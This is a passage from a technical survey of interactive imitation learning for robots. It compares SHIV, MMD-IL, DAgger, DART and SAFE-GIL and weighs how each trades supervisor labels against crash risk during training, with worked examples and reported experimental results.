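The kernel corresponds to placing each state x at a point φ(x) in a space with many more dimensions. All these points are at distance 1 from the origin, and the angle between any two is less than 90 degrees because their similarity is positive. A flat surface can therefore separate all of them from the origin. The algorithm looks for such a surface as far from the origin as possible, while letting some points fall on the wrong side at a price. For n training states, it minimises

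½‖w‖² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ − ρ, subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here w and ρ define the surface, ξᵢ measures how far state i falls on the wrong side, and ν, between 0 and 1, controls the price. In the original space of states, the flat surface becomes a curved boundary. A new state x is inside if

Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) > ρ,

that is, if its weighted similarity to the training states exceeds a threshold. The optimisation sets the weights αᵢ, which are zero for training states well inside the boundary.

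Schölkopf and colleagues prove that ν is an upper limit on the fraction of training states left outside the boundary. In one of their two-dimensional examples, a few points sit in a corner away from the rest. These points have almost no influence on the boundary at ν = 0.5, but they do affect it when ν is lowered to 0.1 or the kernel is made narrower. In a robot's dataset, the isolated points could be its few examples of recovery from a mistake. Whether such states count as familiar can therefore depend on the engineer's choice of ν and kernel width.

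### One boundary for correct predictions and one for errors

A one-class support vector machine uses the positions of states and ignores their labels. The standard version does not distinguish between classes, as Ling (2019) notes in the lecture slides *Reducing Supervisor Burden in DAgger by one class SVM*, so SHIV applies it twice.

After training a policy, the computer compares the policy's action with the supervisor's label at every training state. States with a loss of at most a threshold ε go into the correctly predicted set, and the rest go into the wrongly predicted set. For a choice between left, straight and right, ε is 0, so any mismatch is an error. For continuous actions, the engineer has to choose ε.

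In a grasping experiment, Laskey used the median error as the threshold for high loss. If he took the median over the training states, as seems likely, about half of them would count as wrongly predicted however good the policy became. The threshold would then depend on the other errors in the data rather than on a fixed standard of accuracy.

SHIV fits one boundary around the correct states and another around the errors. It treats a state as safe only if it lies inside the first and outside the second. Laskey describes this as carving holes in the familiar region. He set ν to 0.1 for the correct states and 0.001 for the errors, so up to a tenth of the correct states could fall outside their boundary, but at most a thousandth of the errors could fall outside theirs. Both settings make the algorithm more likely to request a label.

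In a small worked example, a car's state has two coordinates, its offset from the lane centre and its heading error, both in scaled units. The policy is correct at four training states, (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), and wrong at (1.5, 1) and (3, 1). The kernel width is 1. By symmetry, every state in a set has the same weight, so a new state's score is its average similarity to the set. Each set's boundary passes through the states in that set, so the threshold is 0.32 for the correct set and 0.66 for the wrong set.

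| New state | Similarity to correct states (inside if above 0.32) | Similarity to wrong states (inside if above 0.66) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0.5, 1) | 0.37, inside | 0.33, outside | Safe |
| B: (2, 1) | 0.34, inside | 0.74, inside | Risky |
| C: (2.5, 1) | 0.28, outside | 0.74, inside | Risky |
| D: (1, 4) | 0.04, outside | 0.01, outside | Risky |

Like the fork, B is in a familiar region, but the policy makes errors nearby. D is far from all the training data. C fails both checks even though a training state, (3, 1), is only half a unit away. This is because SHIV measures familiarity only against correctly predicted states, which makes its distance test slightly stricter than the definition suggests.

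The result also depends on the kernel width. If the width around the correct states were 0.5, A's score would be 0.04, below the threshold of 0.25, and SHIV would request a label there too. A very wide kernel can instead join separate groups of training states into one region, so that the space between them looks familiar even though the robot has never been there.

### A request for a label does not stop the robot

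Otherwise, SHIV works like DAgger with β set to 0. The computer fits the two boundaries each time it trains a policy, and the supervisor labels only the risky states from the next rollout. The expected number of label requests in a rollout is T times the probability that a visited state is risky. If 30% of the states in a 100-step rollout are risky, the supervisor supplies about 30 labels instead of 100.

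SHIV decides when to request a label but does not influence the robot's movements. In the earlier lane example, SHIV might flag every state after the gust of wind, but the car would still leave the road.

Laskey chose this arrangement deliberately, because a supervisor who takes over changes which states the robot visits and must be available throughout. SHIV avoids both problems, but it lets the learner finish whatever it has started. This did no harm in Laskey's driving experiment, because the simulator returned any car that left the track to a nearby point on the centre line.

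### The earlier method that could take over

SHIV builds on a method in which the distance test could change who was driving. Kim and Pineau (2013), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Imitation Learning*, proposed it as a safer alternative to DAgger, with tasks such as robot-assisted surgery in mind. Their method, MMD-IL, measures the distance between the current state s and a dataset D of n states as

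distance(s, D) = √[k(s, s) − (2/n) Σ k(s, sᵢ) + (1/n²) Σ Σ k(sᵢ, sⱼ)].

With a Gaussian kernel, k(s, s) is always 1 and the double sum depends only on the dataset, so the distance falls as the state's average similarity to the data rises. When the dataset is the four correct states above, the distance is 0.77 at A and 1.11 at D.

If the distance exceeds a threshold α, the supervisor provides an action and the computer compares it with the learner's. If the two differ by more than a second threshold, γ, the robot carries out the supervisor's action and the computer stores the example. Otherwise, the learner stays in control. MMD-IL also keeps a separate policy for each round's data, and at every step it uses the policy whose data are nearest to the current state.

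A takeover in MMD-IL thus requires both an unfamiliar state and a disagreement, whereas in SHIV either warning sign is enough. MMD-IL has better information about the disagreement, because the supervisor has just supplied the right action and the algorithm doesn't have to infer it from neighbouring states. But MMD-IL requests the supervisor's action only if the state looks unfamiliar. With α at 0.9, the car at the fork could drive into the divider without making a request if the data around the fork were dense enough.

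Kim and Pineau first tested MMD-IL on simulated pedal control, in which a car had to accelerate from 2 m/s to 7 m/s and hold that speed. DAgger's learner sometimes exceeded 16 m/s during training. MMD-IL came close to the supervisor's performance after one round and about 200 labels, while DAgger needed at least 800 labels. The distance test can't be credited with the whole difference, since MMD-IL had several policies to choose from and DAgger had one. Kim and Pineau suggest that combining several simple policies also helped.

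They then used a real robotic wheelchair on an indoor track about 3 m wide and 15 m long. It had to pass three fixed obstacles in one experiment, and one obstacle and an oncoming pedestrian in another. To protect the pedestrian, they set α to 0, so the supervisor gave an action at every step. The supervisor's action replaced the learner's whenever the two differed by more than 0.2, with the wheelchair's speeds scaled from 0 to 1. Under DAgger, the learner kept control until a collision was imminent, when the operator ended the run.

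With fixed obstacles, MMD-IL's wheelchair could navigate by itself after the third round and DAgger's after the seventh. DAgger's final policy also wobbled from side to side. Kim and Pineau attribute this to poor labels, because the supervisor found it hard to judge how sharply to turn when the wheelchair did not respond. Setting α = 0 had effectively switched off the distance test, so these trials are evidence only for close correction by a human.

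### How many labels SHIV saved

SHIV can save labels only if many of DAgger's labels are redundant. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) suggests that they often are. In its experiment, a policy trained on 26,373 labels from the teacher's own runs succeeded in 66.7% of test scenes. With the same number of labels gathered by DAgger instead, the success rate was 87.8%, so labels in the states the learner visited were more useful. But most of the gain came from the first DAgger round, which added 20.4 percentage points. The next two rounds added only 2.0 and 1.7, although each brought in about 27,000 more labels.

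Laskey tested SHIV's selection in two simulators. In the first, a car had to follow a randomly generated track with five to seven straight edges. The policy received a view from above, reduced to about 28,000 numbers, and chose between steering left, straight and right. The supervisor, a search program that looked only a limited distance ahead, drove two laps to provide the initial data. It left the track an average of 5.4 times a lap. Over 40 tracks, with six rounds on each, SHIV needed 71% fewer labels than DAgger to perform about as well as this supervisor.

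In the other simulator, a robot arm had to grasp an object on a crowded table without knocking anything off. A person controlled the arm with a game controller, gave one demonstration, and then supplied labels round after round. The penalty for a run was the number of objects knocked off, plus 10 if the arm failed to grasp the target, and training ended when a run had a penalty of zero. SHIV needed 64% fewer labels than DAgger, averaged over eight trials. The object's starting position varied only slightly, with a standard deviation of 3% of the table's width, so the learner didn't face very different layouts.

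Laskey also lists surgical needle insertion, with data from a real robot, among SHIV's test domains, but the thesis gives no separate results for it. The reported savings therefore come from simulation. They also exclude the trials used to choose the kernel widths, in which Laskey tried different values and ran SHIV for three rounds. Such trials are easy to run in a simulator, but on a real machine each one would require more rollouts by an unfinished policy.

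### Risky states that the tests miss

Making fewer requests is an advantage only if SHIV doesn't miss risky states. Laskey therefore used 50 driving tracks to compare five ways of selecting states, each based only on the initial demonstrations. He then ran the first learned policy and measured the share of truly risky states that each method classed as safe. The thesis doesn't define "truly risky" separately for this test, but presumably it means states where the learner's steering differed from the supervisor's.

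The methods were:

- a confidence test, which flags a state close to the line where the policy switches from one action to another
- a committee test, which trains three policies on overlapping parts of the data and flags a state if they disagree
- the distance measure from MMD-IL
- a one-class support vector machine without the separate treatment of errors
- SHIV, with both boundaries

SHIV missed the smallest share, followed by the plain one-class support vector machine. Laskey reports that SHIV's error rate is half that of density-based techniques such as the one in MMD-IL. SHIV did better than the plain version, which suggests that the boundary around past errors adds information beyond distance.

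Confidence and committee tests have trouble because they rely on the policy itself. A state far from the training data may also be far from the boundary between "left" and "straight", which the confidence test treats as certainty. Several policies fitted to similar data can also agree on the same wrong action. Laskey's committee was particularly prone to this because each member trained on 80% of the data, so any two shared at least 60% of it. His result counts against that committee more than against the general idea. Later methods returned to the idea with a measure called "doubt", and others trained a second model to predict the discrepancy between the learner and the supervisor.

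The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A method that flagged every state would have missed nothing and ranked first, even though it saved no labels. The label counts in the other driving experiment show that SHIV did not flag every state, but there are no such counts for the other four methods.

### When the kernel is too wide

Laskey also varied the width of the kernel around the correct states. He ran SHIV for six rounds on each of 40 tracks, then counted how many times the car left the track.

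| Kernel width | Final cost | Labels requested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 4,122 |
| 50 | 5.7 | 3,864 |
| 150 | 5.9 | 1,859 |
| 200 | 6.1 | 1,524 |
| 250 | 6.3 | 1,536 |
| 350 | 13.2 | 521 |

At a width of 1, almost every state looks new, so SHIV requests nearly as many labels as DAgger. Increasing the width from 1 to 200 removes 63% of the requests and raises the cost only slightly. But between 250 and 350, the cost more than doubles. The boundary is then so loose that the learner gets few labels in the states where it errs, and training becomes similar to behaviour cloning.

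Laskey concludes that SHIV tolerates a range of widths, since values from 150 to 250 give similar results. That holds in this simulator, but an engineer with a new robot doesn't know in advance where the range ends. The number of requests is a poor guide, because it falls both when the policy improves and when the boundary is so wide that it misses the policy's mistakes. Only the car's performance distinguishes the two cases, and measuring that on a real robot requires letting the policy drive.

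### The same boundary connected to the controls

A one-class boundary can also steer a robot away from unfamiliar states. *Constraint Estimation and Derivative-Free Recovery for Robot Learning from Demonstrations* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2018) uses one for this after training. The robot follows the learned policy as long as it is well inside the boundary around the demonstrated states. If it gets too close to the edge, a recovery routine makes small trial movements to find a direction that leads back inside. If it finds none, the robot stops. The method assumes that the robot comes to rest after every step, which holds for a position-controlled arm but not for a moving car.

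False alarms matter more with the recovery routine than with SHIV. Lee and colleagues give an example in which every demonstration starts in one region and spends the rest of its steps in another. In a run of 100 steps, the starting region supplies only 1% of the data, so a boundary that may exclude 10% of the data can leave that region out. SHIV would then request an unnecessary label, but a robot with the recovery routine would try to leave its starting position. Lee and colleagues avoid this by fitting a separate boundary for each time step, which can multiply the amount of data required by the number of steps.

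In tests on a surgical robot that followed a line drawn on gauze while a moving platform disturbed it, the method reduced collisions from 76% of runs to 12% and raised completed runs from 24% to 52%. The robot halted before finishing in the remaining 36% of runs with the method. In a simulated pushing task, the recovery routine reduced the collision rate by 83% but lowered the policy's performance by 35%.

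## The case for letting the learner act throughout

A takeover or a recovery routine keeps the robot out of some of the states where its policy fails. The case for letting the learner act throughout is that those states are the most important ones to include in the training data, and nobody can list them in advance. In the forest-drone study, Ross and colleagues describe a drone that was still drifting left after dodging one tree, so it passed the next tree on the left even though going right looked more natural. A pilot flying the same stretch would probably not have reached the states that followed.

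Takeovers also bias the data. Low loss on rollouts with takeovers is evidence that the learner does well when a supervisor can step in, but the finished robot has to work without one.

Some experiments support this view. In the kart game, Ross and colleagues compared DAgger with SMILe, an earlier method in which the supervisor's chance of acting shrinks by a tenth each round. After 20 rounds, SMILe's kart fell off the track about twice per lap. With DAgger, the learner drove alone after the first round, and its kart almost never fell off after five rounds. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting the learner drive, because SMILe's final policy is a random mix of the policies from all rounds, including poor ones.

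*Seeing Through the Displaced Frame* (2026), a study of robotic assembly, varied the error in the robot's information about a fixture's position. In simulated peg insertion, DAgger raised the success rate by 2.7 percentage points with no error, 7.9 points with errors of about 5 mm, and 18.1 points at 10 mm. One would expect this pattern if the learner's own states matter more the further it strays.

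The benefit also depends on how well the learner can copy the supervisor. Laskey compared training on learner rollouts with training on supervisor demonstrations in 100 random grid worlds, where a robot had to reach a goal square and avoid penalty squares. Learner rollouts worked better when the policy was linear and too simple to reproduce the supervisor's decisions. With deep decision trees, the policy matched the supervisor's performance equally fast with either kind of data. Laskey cautions that the task was easy and the data plentiful.

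### The no-regret argument

DAgger's guarantee gives the view its theoretical support. Ross and colleagues took the proof from online learning, which studies algorithms that must commit to a choice before seeing the data that will test it. With β at 0, the argument runs as follows:

1. In round i, the robot runs policy πᵢ, and the states it visits define a loss function ℓᵢ. For any policy π, ℓᵢ(π) is the average surrogate loss of π on those states.
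2. After N rounds, the average of the values ℓᵢ(πᵢ) measures how well the policies did on the states they reached themselves. Let ε_N be the lowest average loss that any single policy, chosen with hindsight, could have had on the same states. The difference between the two averages is the *regret*, γ_N.
3. DAgger trains each new policy on all the data so far, a strategy known as Follow-the-Leader. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction from a single lowest point, the regret shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N.
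4. The average loss of the N policies on their own states is ε_N + γ_N. The best of them can't be worse than the average, so at least one policy has a loss no higher than that on the states it reaches when it acts.

Suppose four successive policies have losses of 0.40, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.04, each measured on the states it visits. The average is 0.18. If the best single policy would have had a loss of 0.03 across all those states, the regret is 0.15. The fourth policy's loss of 0.04 is well below the average.

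A second argument turns this loss into a task cost. Start with a run in which the supervisor takes every step, then give the steps to the learner one at a time, from the first to the last. Each change matters only if the learner chooses a different action at that step. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the supervisor handles everything afterwards. Over T steps, the changes add at most uTε, where ε is the learner's loss on its own states. With enough rounds, the best policy therefore satisfies

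J(learner) ≤ J(supervisor) + uTε_N + a constant that does not grow with T.

If a driver can undo any single steering mistake at a cost of 3, the extra cost over T = 100 steps with ε_N = 0.01 is at most 3 plus the constant. The T²ε bound for behaviour cloning is 100 at the same error rate.

The cost grows in proportion to T only if u stays small. Ross and colleagues explain that u stays small when the supervisor can recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps. In the worst case, u is as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning. This can happen when a car is one command away from its point of no return, because a wrong action there can add to the cost at every remaining step, no matter who drives next. The theorem's guarantee is therefore weakest on tasks where a single mistake can wreck the robot.

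The proof also requires that some policy in the learner's class imitate the supervisor well on all the pooled states. Otherwise ε_N stays high however many rounds the robot runs. Strong convexity holds for the regularised linear controllers that steered the kart and the forest drone, but a neural network's loss is generally not even convex in its weights. Engineers who use DAgger with a deep network therefore rely more on the method's record in practice than on this theorem.

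### Why many practitioners set β to 0

Dropping β to 0 after the first round leaves nothing to tune. It also adds the least to the bound. Rounds in which the supervisor shares control add a penalty of

(2ℓ_max / N) × [n_β + T × (the sum of β over the rounds after n_β)],

where ℓ_max is the largest possible loss and n_β is the last round in which β exceeds 1/T. For T = 100, the bracket equals 1 if β drops to 0 after the first round. It comes to about 9 if β halves each round, and about 54 if β shrinks by a tenth each round, so that schedule needs roughly 54 times as many rounds to make the penalty equally small.

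In the Mario experiment, too, learning was much slower under the slowest schedule, which shrank β by a tenth each round, and the policy was still improving after 20 rounds. But halving β each round did slightly better than dropping it to 0, so the results did not fully match the theoretical ranking.

When β is 0, the robot runs only its own policy, so the supervisor doesn't need to control it in real time and can supply labels after the run. Laskey treats this version as DAgger proper and random mixing as a variant. He also cites a finding by Cheng and Boots that mixing in the supervisor, or starting from its demonstrations, helps DAgger settle on a fixed policy but adds a fixed performance penalty.

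### What the guarantee leaves out

The main objection is that the guarantee covers the policy the engineer keeps at the end, but the robot has to survive all the earlier ones. The proof does limit the average surrogate loss over the rounds, but over a long run that average can be low even if the first policies are terrible. If the four policies in the example above are followed by 96 more with a loss of 0.04 each, the average over 100 rounds is below 0.05. The first policy contributes just 0.004 to that average, even though it was wrong 40% of the time if the loss counts mistaken actions.

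The theorem also does not count damage in a way a robot's owner would accept. It caps the penalty for each step at 1, so wrecking the robot on the first step of a 100-step run adds up to at most 100, the same as doing the task badly throughout. It also assumes that the next round starts with an undamaged robot, which is true of the kart game but not of a drone with a broken rotor.

Even with unlimited rollouts in each round, the theorem requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. With only a few rollouts per round, that number grows with (uT)². Real projects stop far sooner. Ross and colleagues ran 20 rounds in the games and three in each drone experiment. Meeting the guarantee's conditions would therefore expose a robot to far more runs by unfinished policies than have been needed in practice.

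### Running the dangerous rounds in a simulator

The usual reply is to let the learner crash in simulation, where crashing does no damage. Many current systems do all their interactive training this way. The supervisor is a program with access to the full state of the simulated scene, including facts that no sensor on the real robot could measure. The learner receives only the inputs the real robot will have. The program can label every state the learner visits, even mid-fall, without getting tired or reacting late.

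Xue, Ben and colleagues (2025), in *VIRAL*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid this way to walk between two tables, put down one object, pick up another and turn around. They first trained the supervisor by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward), giving it access to the exact positions of the objects and the forces on the robot's fingertips. They also collected 200 demonstrations in the simulator and started the supervisor's practice runs at moments taken from them. This raised its success rate from below 10% to nearly 95%.

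The learner then trained on 64 GPUs, using camera images and readings from the robot's joints. Some of its data came from the supervisor's rollouts and the rest from its own, whereas DAgger's β divides control step by step within a single rollout. Xue and colleagues consider the learner's rollouts critical for correcting errors and the supervisor's useful for a fast start.

On the real humanoid, with no further training, the policy completed 54 of 59 consecutive trials (92%). A human operator with over 1,000 hours of practice on the robot succeeded every time, and one with about an hour succeeded 73% of the time. The policy averaged 20.2 seconds per cycle, slightly faster than the expert's 21.4. The policy didn't have to learn to balance, because a separate, previously trained controller handled the legs and confined the policy's commands to a region of safe, reliable motion. The hardware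 result therefore provides little evidence about letting an imitation learner control a humanoid's balance.

### What goes wrong on the real machine

Training in a simulator reveals only the mistakes the learner makes in simulation. Xue and colleagues found that the real fingers, driven through high gear ratios, moved quite differently from the simulated ones, so the researchers replayed the same grasp on both and adjusted the simulated stiffness and damping until the motions matched. The camera's position also varied between G1 robots and could drift on the same robot. The researchers aligned the simulated view with the real one, then varied the camera position during training, along with lighting, materials and sensor delays.

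Leaving out one such correction can ruin a policy. In *CALM* (2026), a robot arm learned to lift oversized objects partly by sensing the load on its motors. In simulation, DAgger raised the learner's success rate from 62.3% to 76.2%, close to the supervisor's 82.1%. The final policy succeeded in 22 of 30 real trials. A version trained on the simulator's joint forces, without converting them to the motor currents the real arm measures, failed all ten of its trials.

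Camera images cause similar problems. On the real assembly arm in *Seeing Through the Displaced Frame*, with a fixture error of about 5 mm, policies trained without varying the simulated images succeeded in 6% to 50% of trials, depending on the task. Policies trained with varied images succeeded in 84% to 97%. The gap between simulation and hardware is not always large. In *Morphometric Imitation* (2026), policies for a robot hand, also trained in simulation from a fully informed supervisor, succeeded in 89.3% of 300 hardware trials, 4.4 points below their simulated result.

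The learner may also lack the information it needs to copy a fully informed supervisor. If the supervisor turns a door handle correctly because it knows which way the latch works, a learner with only a camera has to guess, even after more rounds of DAgger, because it cannot see the latch. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) follows DAgger with reinforcement learning that uses only success or failure as its signal, partly to compensate for what the learner cannot see.

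Simulated training also covers only the places that someone has built in the simulator. In *IndustryNAU*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a warehouse robot with DAgger, using a planner with a full map as the supervisor, and tested it on 24 routes in six simulated warehouses. When training had included other routes through those warehouses, the robot reached its goal 45.8% of the time and apparently collided with obstacles on 16.1% of its forward moves. When the warehouses were new to it, success fell to 25% and apparent collisions rose to 29.6%. Li and colleagues inferred a collision whenever the robot covered less than 95% of the commanded distance, so the figures don't measure how hard it hit anything. The change of warehouse alone nearly doubled the collision rate, without any added differences between simulated and real hardware.

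Simulation removes the danger of the early rounds, which are the worst ones, but the policy must still run on hardware for the first time. In that run, it controls a machine whose states it has never visited.

### A drone that crashed on purpose

Another way to tolerate crashes is to use a robot that survives them. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) flew a cheap Parrot drone into objects 11,500 times over 40 hours of flying in 20 indoor environments. A hull protected the rotors and was so cheap to replace that the team considered the cost of a catastrophic failure negligible.

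At first the drone picked a random direction, flew straight until it hit something, returned to its starting point and picked another. The accelerometer recorded the moment of impact. Software then labelled the images from the start of each flight as safe for flying forward and those from just before impact as unsafe, and discarded the rest. A neural network learned to tell the two apart. In a second stage, the learned policy flew the drone, so it crashed mainly where the policy was still wrong.

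This second stage resembles DAgger, since the learner's own flights reveal its mistakes. But nobody told the drone what it should have done instead. Its own sensor supplied the labels, so this is self-supervised learning, not imitation. Gandhi and colleagues argue that imitation lacks this kind of data because human pilots do not fly into obstacles they can avoid.

The network evaluated the left part, the right part and the whole of the camera image separately, and the drone turned towards the side that looked clearer. The team tested the drone in six environments, including two used for training.

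| Environment | Average distance before a collision, learned policy | Same, human pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor with glass door | 27.9 m | 84.0 m |
| Office floor | 54.0 m | 99.9 m |
| Building entrance | 42.3 m | 119.6 m |
| Hallway | 115.2 m | 95.7 m |
| Hallway with chairs | 86.9 m | 69.3 m |
| Hall with right-angle turns | 22.4 m | 70.6 m |

The human pilots saw only the drone's camera image. The policy beat them in the two hallways and clearly lost to them elsewhere, but it outperformed a method based on estimated depth in all six environments. Gandhi and colleagues did not compare it with a network trained on the same number of flights that ended before a crash, so the results show that crash data can train a useful policy, but not how much the impacts contributed. The approach also depends on a light drone in a protective hull, so a car on a public road could not gather data this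 way.

### When dangerous states are left out

Most teams with real robots do neither and let someone cut a rollout short. The loss is smaller than one would expect from strict DAgger, because a label given after recovery has become impossible teaches the learner nothing that could have saved the robot. The valuable labels come from just before that point, where recovery is hard but still possible. In the lane example, a takeover at 0.4 m therefore loses the useful labels between 0.4 m and about 1.05 m.

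For the forest drone, Ross and colleagues set the condition that the algorithm can learn some policy that stays within the safe region. This condition is sound, because such a policy never reaches the states where labels are missing. If a learned policy leaves the region in a fraction q of its rollouts, its behaviour outside is untested and can increase the expected total cost by up to qT. With T = 100, the increase is at most 1 if the policy leaves in one of every 100 rollouts, and at most 50 if it leaves in half of them.

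The condition fails when the learner can't detect what is about to push it out. The forest drone, for example, hit trees outside its camera view, and more labels would not have made those trees visible. The same failure can occur when a policy is too simple to represent the necessary turns, when its commands arrive too late, or when a gust is too strong for the robot's motors.

In the dense forest, the final controller flew about 40 m between failures, or about 270 commands. If failures were equally likely at every step, about 31% of ten-second flights would end in failure. That policy did not satisfy the condition, though a better camera or a richer policy might have.

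Early takeovers by the pilot protect the drone during training, but they also shrink the region in which the learner has labels, which makes it harder for the finished policy to stay inside that region. The pilot has to take over sooner when the drone flies faster, so this problem gets worse as crashes become more severe.

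## The case for keeping the supervisor in control

If the learner never acts while the robot gathers data, its mistakes cannot damage anything. Plain behaviour cloning has this advantage, but its demonstrations don't show how to recover from errors. Researchers who want the supervisor to stay in control argue that something other than the learner can push the robot off course, so that the supervisor has to demonstrate the way back. In PLATO, the planner does this by partly copying the learner. Laskey points out that such methods work only if an engineer can modify the supervisor's objectives, which nobody can do with a human driver. With a human, the disturbance has to be applied through the controls.

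### Fitting the noise to the learner's errors

Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, add random noise to the supervisor's commands and fit its size to the errors they expect from the learner. For the lane-keeping car, the method works as follows:

1. The supervisor drives a batch of demonstrations with an initial level of noise, which can be zero.
2. The computer trains a policy on most of the data.
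3. At the remaining states, the computer compares the policy's steering with the supervisor's. The average squared difference becomes the variance of the noise.
4. The engineer can scale this variance to match a guess about the finished policy's error.
5. The supervisor drives another batch. At every step, the computer adds a random error to the supervisor's command before the wheels respond. It stores the original command, without the noise, as the label.
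6. The computer retrains the policy on all the data. Steps 3 to 6 repeat for each further batch.

Suppose the supervisor steers 5 degrees left and the noise is 3 degrees to the right. The wheels turn only 2 degrees left, and the car drifts to the right of its usual line. The supervisor then steers harder to bring it back, which adds a small recovery to the dataset. If the learner's typical error is 2 degrees, the noise has a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Tripling the variance raises that to about 3.5 degrees.

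When a robot has several controls, the computer calculates a covariance matrix,

Σ = average of (a_L − a_S)(a_L − a_S)ᵀ,

where a_L and a_S are the learner's and the supervisor's actions. The noise is then largest in the controls that the learner gets most wrong.

Laskey and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the noise. If the loss at each step is at most 1, the covariate shift over a run is at most T√(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's runs and the supervisor's. Without noise, D is infinite if the learner does something the supervisor never does. They argue that Gaussian noise makes D finite because it gives every command some chance of occurring. But the bound is useless once D reaches 2, because the loss over T steps cannot exceed T anyway. The argument also assumes that the supervisor drives the same way with and without noise, and Laskey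 and colleagues acknowledge that people may not.

### A mustard bottle in a cupboard

In the test on real hardware, a Toyota robot had to push food packages aside to clear a path to a mustard bottle. Four people with robotics experience taught it. Each gave 10 demonstrations without noise, then 30 more under each of three conditions: no noise, noise with three times the measured variance, and noise with six times that variance. Every policy therefore had 40 demonstrations.

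The policies trained with the smaller noise succeeded in 79% of test runs, compared with 72% for the larger noise and 49% for behaviour cloning. Success meant finding the bottle and clearing a path to it, since a separate, pre-planned motion did the grasping. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the larger noise may have been too much for the supervisors, but with 20 test runs per policy, a gap of 7 points could easily be chance. The 30-point gap between the smaller noise and behaviour cloning is less likely to be chance, even with only four supervisors. Laskey and colleagues also report that the three conditions produced similar amounts of data and similar errors on held-back demonstrations, which suggests that the noise helped by reducing covariate shift.

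In Laskey's simulations of four walking and running robots, DART matched DAgger when the policy was a neural network, but DAgger did better on all four when the policy was linear. Randomly chosen noise could work as well as DART's fitted noise if its overall size was right, but much larger or smaller noise gave far worse policies. The engineer therefore has to get the size right before knowing how good the policy will be.

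### When the noise causes the damage

A deliberately wrong command can damage a robot just as an accidental one can. DART draws its noise from the same distribution everywhere, so the computer is as likely to push the car towards a concrete barrier as across an empty lane. At ten commands a second, normally distributed noise exceeds three standard deviations about once every 37 seconds. An engineer can limit the noise to exclude those extremes, but several moderate errors in the same direction can still add up before the supervisor reacts.

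In Laskey's analysis, the noise should be strongest when an expressive model has little data. The supervisor therefore faces the strongest disturbances early in training, when DAgger's learner would also be most dangerous. But the engineer can limit the noise, while the learner's errors are limited only by what the motors can do. The supervisor is also already driving, so they don't need to notice a problem and take over.

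How much noise lowers performance during data collection also varies by task. The drop was small for the simulated humanoid, but another simulated runner's score fell by up to 25% when DART estimated the noise from very little data.

### Pushing the supervisor towards danger

Random noise does not depend on how serious an error would be. *SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Feng and Bansal, 2024) gives the example of a drone for which a small error is far more serious beside a wall than in the middle of a hallway. The method deliberately pushes the robot towards danger so that the demonstrations include more recoveries from states where an error would be serious.

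To find the direction of the push, the computer uses a model of the robot to calculate a value for every state. The value is the closest the robot will come to an obstacle if it steers as well as possible against the worst disturbance of a limited strength. A negative value means that the robot will hit something in that case. The states with negative values include the region of inevitable collision, as well as states where the robot could avoid a collision only without the disturbance. At each step of a demonstration, the computer pushes the command in the direction that lowers the value fastest, with a random strength up to a set maximum. As in DART, the label is the supervisor's own command.

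In a later version of *SAFE-GIL*, Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024) varied the maximum strength in two simulations, one of a wheeled robot avoiding obstacles and one of an aircraft using a camera to taxi along a runway.

| Simulation | Maximum disturbance, as a share of the steering limit | Runs ending in failure | Cost of the safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 20% | 19% | 2,975 |
| | 40% | 11% | 3,089 |
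| | 60% | 7% | 3,156 |
| Aircraft | 10% | 66% | 9.5 |
| | 30% | 63% | 12.6 |
| | 50% | 11% | 14.1 |

Failure means a collision for the robot and leaving the runway for the aircraft. Each task has its own performance scale, but performance on both worsens as the disturbance grows, so the safer policies performed slightly worse. In the wheeled-robot simulation, neither random noise nor DART produced a safer policy than behaviour cloning.

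Ciftci and colleagues also had a person fly a real palm-sized quadrotor between cylinders while the computer disturbed the commands. They tested each finished policy five times in each of four obstacle layouts, two of which were new. The policy trained on ordinary demonstrations collided in 11 of its 20 flights, and the SAFE-GIL policy in none. Twenty flights without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%.

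The method needs a list of what counts as failure and at least a rough model of the robot, which are often missing when engineers choose imitation learning. The quadrotor's model ignored the delay between a command and the resulting tilt, but it was good enough to choose the disturbances. When the same model was used to time overrides of the behaviour-cloned policy in flight, the drone still collided in 40% of runs in one layout. A rough model therefore seems more useful for choosing disturbances than for finding the last moment at which an override can prevent a crash.

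The supervisor must also be able to recover from the disturbances. Ciftci and colleagues warn that the supervisor may fail to do so when the disturbances are strong, and they suggest adding an automatic safety override during demonstrations. Their collision rates are for finished policies, so the rates don't measure how risky the demonstrations were.

### Using a simulator to find the worst push

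Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, replace the full calculation of values with short simulations. At each step, the computer tries hundreds of command sequences, finds those that stay furthest from obstacles, and pushes the robot the opposite way. This requires a simulator but no explicit equations, so it also works for a four-legged robot with many joints. In simulation, raising the maximum disturbance from 30% to 70% of the command limit reduced that robot's collision rate from 37% to 19%. Qiu and colleagues report that disturbances above some size push the robot into unrecoverable states and make the policy worse.

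They also trained a quadrotor policy in simulation and tested it on real hardware from 12 starting positions. It avoided collisions in 9 runs, compared with 3 for behaviour cloning. The cloned policy backed away from an obstacle correctly but then kept flying backwards, even when a gap opened up ahead. Its training data contained little backward flight, whereas the disturbed demonstrations showed the drone retreating, turning and flying through the gap.

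The disturbances put no hardware at risk because a program supplied the demonstrations in simulation. This approach would suit a robot that must not crash in training, provided the simulation is accurate enough.

### Labels from people who are not driving

A second argument for keeping the supervisor in control is that people may give worse labels when they can't see the effect of their corrections. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) tested whether this makes a practical difference. Human-centric sampling means that the person controls the robot, and robot-centric sampling means that the person labels the learner's rollouts.

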